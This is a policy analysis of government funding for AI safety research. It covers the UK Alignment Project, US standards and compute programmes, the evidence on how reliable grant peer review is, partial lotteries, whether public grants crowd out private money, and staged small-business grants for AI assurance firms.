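In February 2026 AISI and its parent department both promised a second round for the summer. In March AISI wrote in *Our priority research areas* that it still expected to reopen applications. But by August it had told researchers on the fund's website, *The Alignment Project*, that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although it expected to offer other academic grants.

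AISI gave no reason, but a lack of money may have been part of the problem. AISI says it awarded over £27 million in the first round, which was all the funding it had announced, so a second round would have needed new contributions.

AISI also lost some of the people who ran the fund. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving announced that he was leaving to return to California for family reasons, and that he would start a nonprofit there. Two other members of AISI's alignment team, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, joined him as founders of Resolution, together with researchers from Timaeus, a nonprofit that studies how neural networks learn. More of the AISI team followed. Neither Irving nor Resolution connects these departures with the missing second round. But the programme relied on expert staff, because each shortlisted applicant was supposed to spend four weeks improving the proposal with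 a research sponsor, so it would have been difficult to run again without several of those experts.

Resolution wants to raise $100 million to $150 million at first, roughly three to four times the Alignment Project's total. It plans to do most of its research itself and may make grants later. If it succeeds in raising the money, alignment theory could get more funding than a second round would have provided. But mathematicians who want to keep their university jobs would still have lost a possible source of support.

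AISI could cancel the second round without a legislative vote, so a university department that spent the spring preparing for it had no guarantee it would happen.

### Money for the American standards centre

Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) for fiscal year 2026, Roll Call reported. Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?* describes CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, as central to the federal government's review of frontier models. CAISI mainly tests AI models and develops standards, so its budget is not comparable to a grant programme's. Its work could still help the other funding instruments, for example by giving a prize sponsor a way to check entries.

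The bill that the House Science Committee approved unanimously in June 2026 would authorise $20 million a year from fiscal year 2027 to 2032, or $120 million in total if Congress appropriates all of it. Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, said $20 million was too little for the centre's responsibilities and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year. He withdrew the amendment after conceding that nobody could yet know how much the centre needed. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also favoured a higher figure and promised to work on it before the bill went further.

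Obernolte withdrew a second amendment, which would have removed a limit on how many "critical technical experts" CAISI could hire. This limit could matter as much as the budget. If CAISI had five times the money but couldn't hire more people who understand the models, it would have to spend much of the increase on equipment or contractors.

The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. Chris Fall resigned three months after his appointment in April 2026, and the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology took over temporarily. According to press reports, Fall's predecessor, Collin Burns, lost the job after the White House realised that he had worked for Anthropic. Ruling out people with his background leaves a government with far fewer experts to choose from.

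### Computing time as a grant

A government can give researchers computing time instead of cash, as the National AI Research Resource does for American academics. A federal task force recommended a pilot in 2023, and it began in 2024 under an executive order from President Biden. President Trump revoked the order, but the National Science Foundation said in 2025 that the pilot was still operating, according to FedScoop's *Senators take another swing at bill to codify federal AI resource*.

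Bills in both chambers would make the resource permanent. The House Science Committee approved its version 29–0 at the same meeting as the CAISI bill. Besides computing time, the Senate version would provide datasets, training, places to test AI systems, and structured access to AI models, meaning access under agreed conditions. Structured access could be especially useful to safety researchers, who may learn little about how a model works from the chat window ordinary customers use.

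Obernolte argues that without the resource, advanced research will happen only behind closed doors at large companies. This applies strongly to safety research, since a researcher who can run only small models can't tell whether a problem appears in large ones. But the resource is for AI research in general, so a professor could use the computing time to look for hidden goals in a model or to make it better at writing advertisements.

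Free computing time also doesn't cover salaries, and it doesn't help a team that has nobody to run the experiments. This is a good reason to give both money and computing time, as the Alignment Project did.

### What research have the grants produced?

Government grant money for AI safety is easier to trace than the research it funded, partly because most of the British grants are recent. AISI's Systemic Safety projects were still under way in May 2026, and the Alignment Project had announced its awards only in February.

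One early result is the September 2026 paper *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, which credits grants from the Alignment Project and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). A language model normally learns from a huge collection of text before its developer trains it to behave well. Alignment midtraining adds a stage between the two, which might include documents about how the model should behave. This is meant to help good behaviour carry over to situations that the final training doesn't cover. OpenAI published work on how far this happens in March 2026, so the grants helped outside researchers examine a method that a leading developer was also studying.

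The paper shows that some of the money led to finished research within about seven months of the announcement. That research may not have depended on public money, because Coefficient Giving might have been willing to pay for all of it.

The National Science Foundation's grants are older, and their recipients presented their work at the 2025 workshop. We would learn little about safety from a list of papers and posters. It would be more useful to know whether a manufacturer had changed the design of an autonomous vehicle because of one of these projects, or whether a regulator had started using one of their tests.

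AISI could estimate how much new research its Alignment Project caused by following up with the roughly 40 shortlisted applicants it rejected. If 30 of them did their projects with other money within two years, many of the fund's 60 awards probably went to research that would have happened anyway. If only five did, the case for another round would be much stronger. The fairest comparison would be between applicants who narrowly succeeded and those who narrowly failed, since the best proposals would have attracted other funders most easily.

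## Who should choose the grants when experts disagree?

Suppose a mathematician asks for £300,000 to prove that a certain training method cannot make very simple models deceptive. A reviewer who thinks only proofs will hold for systems cleverer than their designers might call it the best proposal of the year. Another reviewer, who runs experiments on current models, might say that theorems about very simple models have never helped her understand real ones. Both know the subject well, but they disagree about what kind of research can make AI safe, and reading the proposal more carefully won't settle that.

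A clinical trial eventually shows which experts were right about a drug, but most AI safety questions have no equivalent test. A funder therefore gets little feedback on its past choices and can't easily learn which reviewers to trust. Citations are a poor substitute because researchers may cite a safety paper for helping them build more capable systems. The field also moves so quickly that if a panel meets once a year, developers may have replaced the model an applicant wants to study before anyone reads the proposal.

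### How well do review scores predict results?

Most of the evidence comes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which gives applications a percentile score. A score of 5 puts an application among the best 5 percent. One analysis of more than 130,000 grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008 compared grants from the same field and year, adjusting for each applicant's publications, earlier grants and institution. Grants with scores about 10 points worse earned roughly 15 percent fewer citations and led to 7 percent fewer papers. Reviewers apparently learned something from the proposals that they couldn't have learned from the applicants' CVs.

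Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the 102,740 of these grants that scored 20 or better, because NIH now rarely funds anything worse. Within that group, scores explained about 1 percent of the variation in citations. If you picked one grant at random from the more cited half and one from the less cited half, the more cited grant would have the better score about 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score of zero, 17 percent produced no citations. *Research Funding*, an essay in favour of lotteries, cites two smaller NIH studies that also found scores to be a poor guide.

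These results conflict less than they seem to. A score is a very weak predictor of how a single grant will do, because citations vary enormously for other reasons. But in the data of Fang and colleagues, each one-point improvement in score was associated with almost 10 more citations on average, and the typical grant received only about 128. A funder making hundreds of awards could gain a good deal by following the scores, even if each choice was close to chance.

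Fang and colleagues think part of this gain may not be real. Researchers cite more papers than they used to, and NIH has become more selective, so recent grants tend to have both better scores and more citations. The larger analysis avoids that problem by comparing grants from the same year, but it includes many grants that would be too weak to win funding today. Both analyses cover only funded grants, so neither can show whether reviewers turned down the best ideas.

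### Do reviewers agree with each other?

For *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (2018), Pier, Brauer and colleagues copied NIH's review procedure and had 43 reviewers assess 25 real applications. They found no agreement among the reviewers about which applications were better. The outcome of a review seemed to depend more on the reviewer than on the proposed research. Pier explained in UW–Madison's *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* that each reviewer was consistent, but that reviewers differed in how they turned a given number of weaknesses into a score.

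Meeting to discuss the applications doesn't solve this. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) reports on four mock panels, measuring agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Before discussion, agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08. Afterward, agreement within each panel rose to 0.67, but agreement between panels was slightly below zero. Panel members had persuaded each other, and a different panel would have reached a different shared view.

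However, all 25 applications in Pier's experiment had won NIH funding, which put them in roughly the top 18 percent. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, argue that reviewers of such similar proposals have few differences to agree about. They measure reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between proposals. For 2,076 NIH applications of every quality, the reliability of a single reviewer was 0.34. If *r* is the reliability of one reviewer, the average score of *n* reviewers has a reliability of

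*nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With three reviewers, that gives 1.02 / 1.68, or a respectable 0.61. But when Erosheva and colleagues kept only the best two-thirds of the applications, their main estimate fell to zero. So reviewers can be fairly good at telling strong proposals from weak ones and still be unable to rank the strong ones. This doesn't fully settle the dispute, because an experiment in which 412 scientists reviewed 48 NIH proposals also found low agreement, even though half of those proposals had not been funded.

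*The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* supports the same conclusion as Erosheva's results. Pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding 81 to 82 percent of the time for poorer applications, but only 33 to 35 percent for the top-scoring ones. Some of this gap is expected from chance alone, because two reviewers who each approved a random fifth of all applications would also agree far more often about rejections than about approvals.

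Agreement was much higher in at least one large scheme. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports that experts assessing proposals for these European Union research grants generally agreed closely, perhaps partly because the proposals were so good. But high agreement doesn't always help a funder choose. If three reviewers give every proposal about 90 out of 100, the funder still doesn't know which ones to pay for.

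The largest recent study, *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), covers 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. It estimates the reliability of a single reviewer at between 0.18 and 0.29. A funder would need 8 to 14 reviewers per application to reach 0.75, a common standard for good reliability. Reviewing the 101 applications on the Alignment Project's shortlist to that standard would take 808 to 1,414 reviews. AI safety is a small field, so many of the people qualified to write them would have applied for the money themselves or would work with someone who had.

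Choosing better reviewers may not help much either. Hesselberg and colleagues found that specialists disagreed more than general panel members did, by about 15 percent of the average disagreement, although they had expected specialists to agree more. Reviewers who habitually differed from the others accounted for only 3 percent of the variation in disagreement, so dropping the harshest and most generous ones would change little. Disagreement was greatest in the humanities and lowest in mathematics and the natural sciences, which might suggest that a field without agreed methods is harder to review. But Hesselberg and colleagues cite an earlier Austrian study that found reviewers more reliable in the humanities than in the biosciences.

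### Letting one person decide

Averaging scores has another drawback in a divided field. Suppose three reviewers mark proposals out of 10. The mathematician's proposal gets 9, 9 and 3, averaging 7, and loses to one that all three reviewers gave 7.5. A fund that ranks proposals by average score will tend to choose work that no school of thought objects to, so it will probably miss neglected ideas.

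A programme officer, an employee with authority to shape a research portfolio and choose its projects, can back the mathematician anyway. The best-known examples work at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds risky research for the US military, and at agencies modelled on it. *Funding Breakthrough Research*, by Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, identifies two key elements of this model: a flexible organisation, and programme officers with significant authority to design programmes, select projects and manage them actively. A programme officer who sees a promising result in March can move money to it in April without waiting for a panel.

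Azoulay and colleagues think the model suits research with a definite mission on early-stage technologies, where the existing system for developing new ideas works badly. AI safety fits this description rather well, because it has a mission, its methods are immature, and companies have little reason to pay for much of the work. Britain's ARIA, which runs Safeguarded AI, is an attempt to use the same model.

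The evidence for giving programme managers this much freedom is mostly a record of successes. Issues in Science and Technology's *A New Model for Philanthropy?* gives the example of Dan Wattendorf, a DARPA programme manager whose vision led to an important early effort on mRNA vaccines. Such cases show what a good manager can do, but not how often managers with the same freedom funded work that came to nothing, and it is hard to know what a panel would have done with the money. The same article notes that governments have had trouble creating agencies like DARPA.

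An officer's judgement also replaces everyone else's, so if the officer believes that only formal proofs matter, the whole portfolio rests on that belief. A government could reduce this risk by dividing the budget between several officers from different schools of thought and appointing them for fixed terms. That would require several people who understand the field and would accept a government salary, when frontier developers want to hire the same people. Officers also leave, as several of the Alignment Project's experts did, and a departure would do more harm to a programme built around one person's vision.

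### Drawing lots among the good proposals

If reviewers are good at rejecting weak proposals but bad at ranking strong ones, a funder could use a partial lottery. Reviewers remove proposals below a minimum standard, and the funder chooses among the rest at random until the money runs out. Fang and colleagues suggest that NIH could identify the top 20 percent of applications and then choose among them by lottery or according to its programme priorities. Pier and her co-authors also recommend a lottery after screening, according to UW–Madison's *No Agreement Among Reviewers of Grant Applications*. By 2016, New Zealand's Health Research Council was using a lottery for its Explorer Grants.

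An invented example shows when this makes sense. A fund receives 100 proposals and can pay for 20, at £50,000 each. The best 10 would each bring society £300,000 of benefit, the next 30 would each bring £100,000, and the other 60 would bring nothing. Reviewers can spot the 60 weak proposals but struggle to tell the best 10 from the next 30.

| How the fund chooses | Best projects funded | Good projects funded | Weak projects funded | Total benefit |
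|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery among all 100 | 2 | 6 | 12 | £1.2 million |
| Screening, then a lottery among 40 | 5 | 15 | 0 | £3.0 million |
| Screening, then a noisy ranking | 6 | 14 | 0 | £3.2 million |
| Screening, then a ranking biased against unusual ideas | 4 | 16 | 0 | £2.8 million |
| Screening, then a perfect ranking | 10 | 10 | 0 | £4.0 million |

The lottery rows give average results. Screening adds £1.8 million, and the noisy ranking adds only £200,000 more. That is £5,000 for each of the 40 finalists, or a month's pay for a researcher who earns £60,000 a year. If ranking takes more than £5,000 of applicants' and reviewers' time per finalist, the lottery is better.

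A ranking can easily use up that much, because it rewards applicants for polishing their proposals. If all 40 finalists spend an extra two weeks on theirs, the fund still makes 20 awards, but researchers have lost time worth £100,000. Under a lottery, a proposal only has to meet the minimum standard, so further polishing doesn't improve its chances.

A programme officer might do much better than the lottery or somewhat worse. An officer with the right instincts who found eight of the best ten would produce £3.6 million of benefit, while one who favoured the wrong school of thought and found only three would produce £2.6 million. If both were equally likely, the average benefit would be £3.1 million, barely more than the lottery's, and the result would be much less predictable.

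The case for a lottery weakens if a few projects are worth vastly more than the rest. Suppose each of the best ten is worth £3 million. The noisy ranking still picks only one more of them than the lottery does, but its advantage rises from £200,000 to £2.9 million, or £72,500 per finalist. It would then be worth paying for a lot of reviewing. AI safety could well be like this, since one reliable test for deception might matter more than dozens of modest improvements. But the ranking must be at least slightly better than chance, which isn't guaranteed in a field divided into schools. If the ranking is biased, the higher value of the best projects would increase the fund's losses.

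A lottery also depends heavily on screening. If a third of the 60 weak proposals got through, the average benefit would fall from £3.0 million to £2.0 million. Erosheva and colleagues found that reviewers disagreed a good deal about proposals in the middle of the range, where a funder might want to set the cutoff. A strict cutoff would bring back the dispute between schools of thought that the lottery was supposed to avoid. For AI safety, reviewers should probably judge whether the work is competent and relevant, and leave aside whether they find the approach promising. They would also have to remove projects that could do harm, such as research likely to produce a method for bypassing every model's safeguards.

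Chance can also produce a lopsided portfolio. A fund that wanted to support both theory and experiments could hold a separate draw for each. It could also fund the few proposals that every reviewer loved and draw lots among the rest. That would fit the NIH data, in which grants scoring 2 or better earned clearly more citations than those with worse scores.

Fang and colleagues base their case for lotteries on the weakness of review scores. They don't compare lottery-funded research with research chosen by a panel, so their results are a good reason to try a lottery on part of a budget but a weaker reason to use one for all of it.

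### How does the UK AI Security Institute choose?

The Alignment Project combined expert review with some of the work of a programme officer. Applicants to its first round, in 2025, began with a short expression of interest. AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allowed up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on the planned results and timetable, and 200 on the budget. Applicants also listed their five most relevant pieces of earlier work. The short format saved time for the large majority who were not shortlisted.

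AISI scheduled one week between the deadline and the shortlist. It received more than 800 applications, so those three answers alone could have run to almost a million words. Reviewers seem to be best at quick screening, but it may be unfair to unfamiliar ideas, which take longer to explain.

Reviewers judged whether a proposal was relevant, feasible, innovative and likely to lead to practical use, and whether the team could carry it out. These criteria can conflict. A new line of theory is innovative partly because nobody knows whether it is feasible, and it may have no practical use for years. AISI welcomed newcomers to alignment but asked for evidence of a track record, which probably favoured established researchers from other fields over people at the start of their careers.

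The research sponsors spent four weeks with shortlisted applicants and could reshape a project before it started, as a programme officer does. For example, a sponsor might tell a mathematician that a small change in assumptions would make a theorem apply to how developers actually train models. But applicants may adopt their sponsors' opinions to improve their chances, making the proposals more alike.

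But AISI's *How to apply* gave the final choice to a panel independent of the sponsors, so nobody had to judge a proposal they had helped to write. Each funder could also score applications by its own criteria, so an unusual proposal that didn't interest one funder might still appeal to another. The process was meant to take eight to ten weeks from the deadline, much less than a yearly cycle, but the awards weren't announced publicly until February 2026.

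The Challenge Fund also pays monthly in arrears against milestones, which limits how much AISI loses on a bad choice. Because it can stop early, it doesn't have to be as good at choosing. If an average award of £450,000 were spread evenly over 18 months, AISI would pay £25,000 a month and would have spent £100,000 on a project that stalled after four months.

Milestones suit some projects better than others. A team building a test can promise a working version by June, but a mathematician may discover in the second month that the planned theorem is false. It might then be most useful to drop the theorem and study why it fails. AISI checks at the end of each project whether the team achieved the agreed outcomes, so the mathematician would need a sponsor willing to change them. Otherwise the payment rules would encourage applicants to promise only what they knew they could deliver.

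AISI could add a lottery to this process without giving up much expert judgement. A future panel with 60 awards for 101 finalists, as in the first round, could fund its 40 favourites, reject the 21 it liked least, and draw lots for the last 20 awards among the remaining 40. Only luck would separate the winners of the draw from the losers, so comparing their later work would be a fairer test of how much research the grants had added than comparing applicants the panel had narrowly accepted with those it had narrowly rejected. With only 20 applicants in each group, though, only a large difference would be convincing.

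## Do public grants displace philanthropic and corporate money?

A government grant of £500,000 may leave a safety nonprofit with much less than £500,000 of extra money. If a foundation was about to give the nonprofit £400,000 but decides not to because of the grant, the nonprofit gains only £100,000. This is called crowding out, which means that public funding causes private or philanthropic funding to fall. The safety field as a whole still gains the full £500,000 if the foundation gives its £400,000 to another safety group, but only £100,000 if the foundation spends the money on malaria nets.

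Crowding out can also happen because grant recipients do less fundraising. A director who has two years of salaries secured has less reason to seek money from foundations. Even when nobody gives less, public money can bid up researchers' pay, so that total spending rises but the amount of research hardly changes.

Public money can also attract private money, which is called crowding in. A grant from an expert body gives donors evidence that a little-known group is competent. A grant can also cover part of a fixed cost that donors can't meet by themselves. Suppose a shared laboratory for testing models costs £10 million, and three foundations would each give £3 million, but only if they were sure it would open. They are £1 million short, so none of them gives, and a £1 million grant would bring in £9 million. Grants that train doctoral students also help other funders by enlarging the pool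 of people they can hire, although this takes years.

### What happens to a charity's other income?

The simplest economic theory predicts that government grants completely crowd out private donations. *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?* (Andreoni 2019) explains that this theory assumes donors care only about how much a charity can spend. Such donors don't mind whether the money comes from gifts or taxes, so they cut their gifts by as much as the government adds. Real donors often enjoy giving or want others to see them give, so the theory probably overstates crowding out.

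The amount of private giving that grants displace is hard to measure because some events increase both. After a hurricane, for example, donors and the government both give more to the Red Cross, which makes it look as if grants attract donations. In 1998 the economist Abigail Payne tried to remove this bias by using only the part of the change in grants that she could predict from a state's total payments to individuals. Her estimate of the donations displaced by each dollar of grants rose from zero to about 50 cents.

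In *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?*, Andreoni and Payne (2011) applied a similar method to the tax returns of 8,062 American charities from 1985 to 2002. Most of these charities provided social services, housing or food. The table shows their main estimate of how a $1,000 grant affects a charity.

| Change in the charity's finances | Amount |
|---|---|
| Government grant | +$1,000 |
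| Donations lost because the charity does less fundraising | −$772 |
| Change in donations for other reasons | +$45 |
| Fundraising costs saved | +$137 |
| Net gain | +$410 |

Donations fall by $727 in total, entirely because the charity chooses to do less fundraising. This result depends somewhat on which charities are in the sample. When some groups are left out, donors' own reactions account for up to 30 percent of the crowding out.

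Unlike these charities, an AI safety nonprofit may depend on two or three foundations that read its accounts before they give. A food bank raises money from thousands of people who have probably never heard of its government grants. Andreoni and Payne also dropped charities that never reported fundraising costs, since those charities couldn't cut them. A safety group whose only fundraising was a few applications by its director might therefore have been left out of the sample.

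Andreoni and Payne's later paper, *Crowding Out Charitable Contributions in Canada*, found that public grants to thousands of Canadian charities crowded out close to 100 percent of their value in private giving. Gifts from individuals hardly changed, and part of the loss came from other charities giving less. Professional funders may therefore react to grants much more than the public does, which is a bad sign for AI safety research because it relies on such funders.

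British evidence is more encouraging. Andreoni, Payne and Sarah Smith studied more than 5,000 applications that charities made between 2002 and 2005 for National Lottery grants of over £60,000. A panel of citizens scored the applications and then met to pick the winners, and some charities won while others with similar or slightly better scores lost. The economists compared how the incomes of winners and losers changed, and found that grants did not completely displace other money and seemed to attract some. The effect was strongest for charities with incomes below £1 million a year, and it lasted well beyond the year of the award. A new group of independent evaluators has more in common with these small charities than with a large, well-known nonprofit.

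### Do companies cut their own research?

A company that receives public money for research it had already planned can spend its own money on something else. *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?* (David, Hall and Toole, 1999) reviewed 33 sets of results on whether this happens. Public money replaced private research spending in 9 of the 19 studies of individual laboratories and companies, but in only 2 of the 14 studies of whole industries or countries.

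David and colleagues give several reasons for this difference. Companies may build on research that the government has funded at other companies, which a study of one company would miss. But a scientific breakthrough can also draw public and private money into an industry at the same time, so the two can rise together without one causing the other. They decline to give a single answer for all programmes because the studies cover different countries, technologies and kinds of funding. Much of the evidence concerns American government contracts with manufacturers. Later studies have more often found that subsidies increase private research.

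One study in the review is more relevant to university grants. Toole found that public basic research led American drug companies to invest more of their own money after six to eight years. When the stock of public research grew by 1 percent, company research grew by about half a percent. AI developers could also invest more in response to academic safety research that helps them build a more reliable product. They have less reason to follow up a proof that would help every developer equally, because they could not patent and sell it as a drug company can a new medicine.

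*The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen, 2025) found that government-funded research crowds in private money, meaning that companies spend more on research as a result. The study used data on industries in rich countries and on individual French companies. It concentrated on changes in research spending caused by defence budgets, because governments set these largely for military reasons and not because an industry has promising ideas. According to the 2019 version, as quoted in The National Interest's *Note to Trump*, a 10 percent rise in government-funded research led to a 4.3 percent rise in privately funded research.

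That percentage can't be carried over to AI safety. In a field with $30 million of public money and $1 billion of private money, it would imply, implausibly, that $3 million of extra grants produced $43 million of extra private research. Governments also often buy the finished product in defence, so a company may invest its own money in the hope of winning a large order, an incentive that doesn't exist for theoretical alignment research.

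### More research or higher pay?

Most research spending goes on salaries, and it takes years to train a scientist. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, argues that much of any increase in public funding therefore goes to higher pay for existing researchers. Using American wage data, he finds that government research spending raised scientists' pay significantly, especially in fields related to defence. He concludes that the usual estimates of the effectiveness of research policy may be 30 to 50 percent too high.

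Suppose, for example, that AI safety has 500 researchers who each earn $200,000, for a total of $100 million. A government adds $20 million, which would hire 100 more people at the same pay. But employers have to compete for them, and pay rises to $220,000 for everyone. The $120 million now pays for about 545 researchers, so spending has grown by 20 percent but the number of researchers by only 9 percent. Half of the new money has gone to raises for the original 500.

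If 100 of the researchers work for a developer that gets no public money and hires nobody, higher wages raise its safety payroll from $20 million to $22 million. An economist who looked only at spending would conclude that the grants had crowded in $2 million. David and colleagues think this effect helps explain why studies of whole industries so rarely find crowding out. A small nonprofit facing the same wage increase on a fixed budget would have to let someone go. Goolsbee's own example of the wage effect is computer makers that had to pay their electrical engineers more because of federal spending on other companies' research.

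Forbes ASAP's *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (1999) reports that federal research spending between 1968 and 1994 raised pay for aeronautical and electrical engineers, but not for civil and chemical engineers, whose work had little to do with defence. The 2019 version of the paper by Moretti and colleagues found that companies had employed more research staff, so higher pay did not account for all the extra private spending.

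AI safety has the same shortage of specialists, and developers want to hire many of them. A safety group that recruits from a developer's product teams adds to safety research even if the total number of AI researchers stays the same, but one that recruits from a university safety group adds much less. The Alignment Project probably got more research for its money by funding mathematicians and economists who were new to the subject than it would have by competing for established alignment researchers. Grants of computing time also put less pressure on pay. A tax credit has the same problem, since developers that claim it will be trying to hire the same people.

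For now, philanthropy probably affects pay more than governments do. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving says it encourages the groups it funds to consider larger budgets, including higher salaries to compete for top talent. A university hiring on an ordinary government grant has to compete with those salaries as well as the ones AI developers pay.

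### Who pays for safety research now?

In 2024, Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and programmes that bring people into the field. It committed $351 million in 2025 and expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, about ten times what the Alignment Project had raised from all its partners.

Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant was a $160 million commitment in July 2026 to Geoffrey Irving's nonprofit, Resolution. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is certain and $52 million depends on how well its hiring goes and how much computing it needs. The process took six weeks from the first conversation. Resolution plans to use a small part of the money for grants to other researchers. It says its pay is well above what nonprofits and universities usually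 offer, though it won't match the shares that developers give their staff.

Other philanthropies also fund the field, often together. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the backers of one research nonprofit. But there are few funders to choose from. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a guide for mathematicians who want to enter the field, gives four examples of grantmakers, and AISI is the only government body among them.

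Developers pay for some outside research too. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a round of more than $5 million in grants to 11 groups. The money came from the AI Safety Fund, which several developers set up with philanthropic partners. In August 2026, Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* offered up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's service for customising models. Researchers can use the credits to study the safety of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The company had recently released two such models, so it had a business reason to want this research.

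Much larger sums may follow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion to causes that include technical ways of making society more resilient to AI. Nobody outside the foundation can tell how much of that will reach safety research. Coefficient Giving and Resolution both expect more philanthropic money, and Resolution mentions Anthropic's stock market listing as a possible source.

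A government's grants are too small to displace much of Coefficient Giving's budget, but a large part of any one grant could still go to a project that Coefficient Giving would have funded. Coefficient Giving says it aims to make progress on neglected problems, not to move money for its own sake. It therefore resembles the donor in the simplest theory, who gives less when someone else pays. But it would probably put much of what it saved into other safety work, since it says staff time is its main constraint, and a government that took over a project would free a grantmaker to look at another.

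### Did the Alignment Project crowd in private money?

The Alignment Project started with just over £15 million and partners including Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and Schmidt Sciences. AISI reported that OpenAI, Microsoft and other new contributors later added £12 million, of which £5.6 million came from OpenAI.

This looks like crowding in, plausibly because AISI had already paid the fixed cost of finding good projects. OpenAI told Business Today that its money would not influence the selection and would only allow the fund to support more of the projects it had vetted. £5.6 million pays for about 12 projects at the average award of £450,000.

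But partners gave the £12 million in total, and the fund crowded in only the part they would not otherwise have spent on safety. If they would have spent it all on product development or kept it in the bank, the fund crowded in £12 million. If they would have given half to other safety researchers, it crowded in £6 million. If they would have given all of it to other safety researchers, the fund only changed who received the money, although AISI's experts may have spent it better. It is also impossible to calculate how much private money each public pound attracted, because the £15 million already included private contributions.

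Trends over time don't settle the question either. Coefficient Giving's commitments doubled in the year that Britain opened the Challenge Fund and the Alignment Project. Coefficient Giving attributes the increase to rapid progress in AI and to experts now expecting very powerful systems sooner. The same progress gives governments a reason to act, so public and private funding can rise together even if neither affects the other.

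The lottery study suggests a better test. AISI could collect the financial accounts of applicants that narrowly won or lost, then compare how much each group raised from other sources before and after the decision.

Even comparing grant winners with losers could mislead in a field with so few funders. If a foundation moves £400,000 from a winner to a loser, the winner's private income falls by £800,000 relative to the loser's. This looks like severe crowding out, but the field has lost nothing. The comparison can also err in the opposite direction, if a foundation treats the award as a mark of quality and moves money from the loser to the winner.

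To detect an effect on the whole field, a government would have to compare research topics instead of applicants. It could list 20 comparable topics, pick 10 at random for its next call for proposals, and track private spending on all 20 for several years. Money could still move between topics, and a single grant the size of Resolution's could obscure the result. Asking donors to record their planned safety budgets before they join a public fund would be much cheaper, but donors would have an incentive to understate those budgets.

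### Would matching rules help?

If grants reduce donations mainly because charities stop fundraising, a government can require them to continue. Andreoni and Payne suggest that charities could be required to match a fraction of their grants with new private donations. In their main estimate, a charity that kept up its fundraising after a $1,000 grant would keep all its existing donations and gain another $45. The rule would help less where donors withdraw by choice, because a charity can't make a foundation give.

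In AI safety, requiring each recipient to raise matching private money would also give private funders a veto. If a £500,000 grant required £250,000 of new private money, a group whose approach didn't appeal to the few large funders could lose both sums. An evaluator that relied on developers for the match could also lose both if it had just embarrassed them. Public money would then go to work that private funders already support, although the main reason for a grant is to reach work they neglect. Small groups would struggle most to raise the match, even though the lottery study suggests that crowding out is least of a problem for them.

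Matching contributions to a common fund would be better. The government could promise £1 for every new £1 that donors put in, and an independent panel could choose the projects, so that no single donor could block one. Donors might still move money from other safety grants to earn the match. The government could match only increases in a donor's total safety giving, but it would then reward growth that was going to happen anyway. If Coefficient Giving commits $1 billion in 2026, $649 million of it would count as new under this rule.

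Because there are so few large funders, a government can also ask them, before it makes an award, whether they are likely to fund the same applicant. It could also find out where else the applicant has applied. If Coefficient Giving is about to pay for the whole project, the public money can go to the next project on the list. Each funder might wait for the other to pay, so the government would need to set a date after which it decides without an answer.

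## Can staged small-business grants build AI assurance firms?

Some safety research can become a product. AI assurance firms test, audit and certify AI systems, and sell this work as a service or software. A hospital might pay one to find out whether its chatbot tells people with chest pain to stay at home. A bank might buy a tool that monitors its lending model for unfair refusals. AI developers also sometimes hire outsiders to attack a model before its release.

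An assurance start-up needs money before it has customers. A government can provide it in stages, giving a little to many firms and then more to those that do well. The United States has done this in other fields since 1982 through the Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) programme. The Small Business Administration (SBA) oversees SBIR and a smaller sister programme. SBA's *Administrator Loeffler Applauds SBIR-STTR Reauthorization* (2026) reports that the two programmes have invested more than $81 billion in over 34,000 businesses, including Qualcomm and Illumina when they were start-ups.

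### How do the three stages work?

Eleven federal agencies run SBIR competitions on topics they choose. *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy* (Howell, 2019) reports that, as of 2017, each agency had to spend 3.2 percent of its budget for outside research on the programme. Applicants must be for-profit, majority American-owned firms with fewer than 500 employees, which excludes the nonprofits that do much of the independent evaluation of AI models. The government takes no shares in the winners and doesn't ask them to contribute their own money.

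A start-up with an idea for detecting hidden goals in AI models could use a first-stage award to find out whether the idea is feasible, perhaps by trying it on a few small models. These awards provide up to $323,090 for six to twelve months of work, according to Mondaq's *Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) 101*. If the results are good, the firm can apply for a second-stage award of up to $2,153,927, usually over two years, to turn its method into a working product. Agencies can set lower limits. NASA's are $225,000 for the first stage and $1,275,000 for the second, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA shifts SBIR/STTR to BAA model with higher funding caps* (2026).

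The third stage provides no SBIR money. The firm looks for private customers, or a federal agency buys the product with money from its own budget. The agency can buy without holding another competition and with no limit on the price. Howell notes that the Defense Department often makes such purchases but the Energy Department doesn't.

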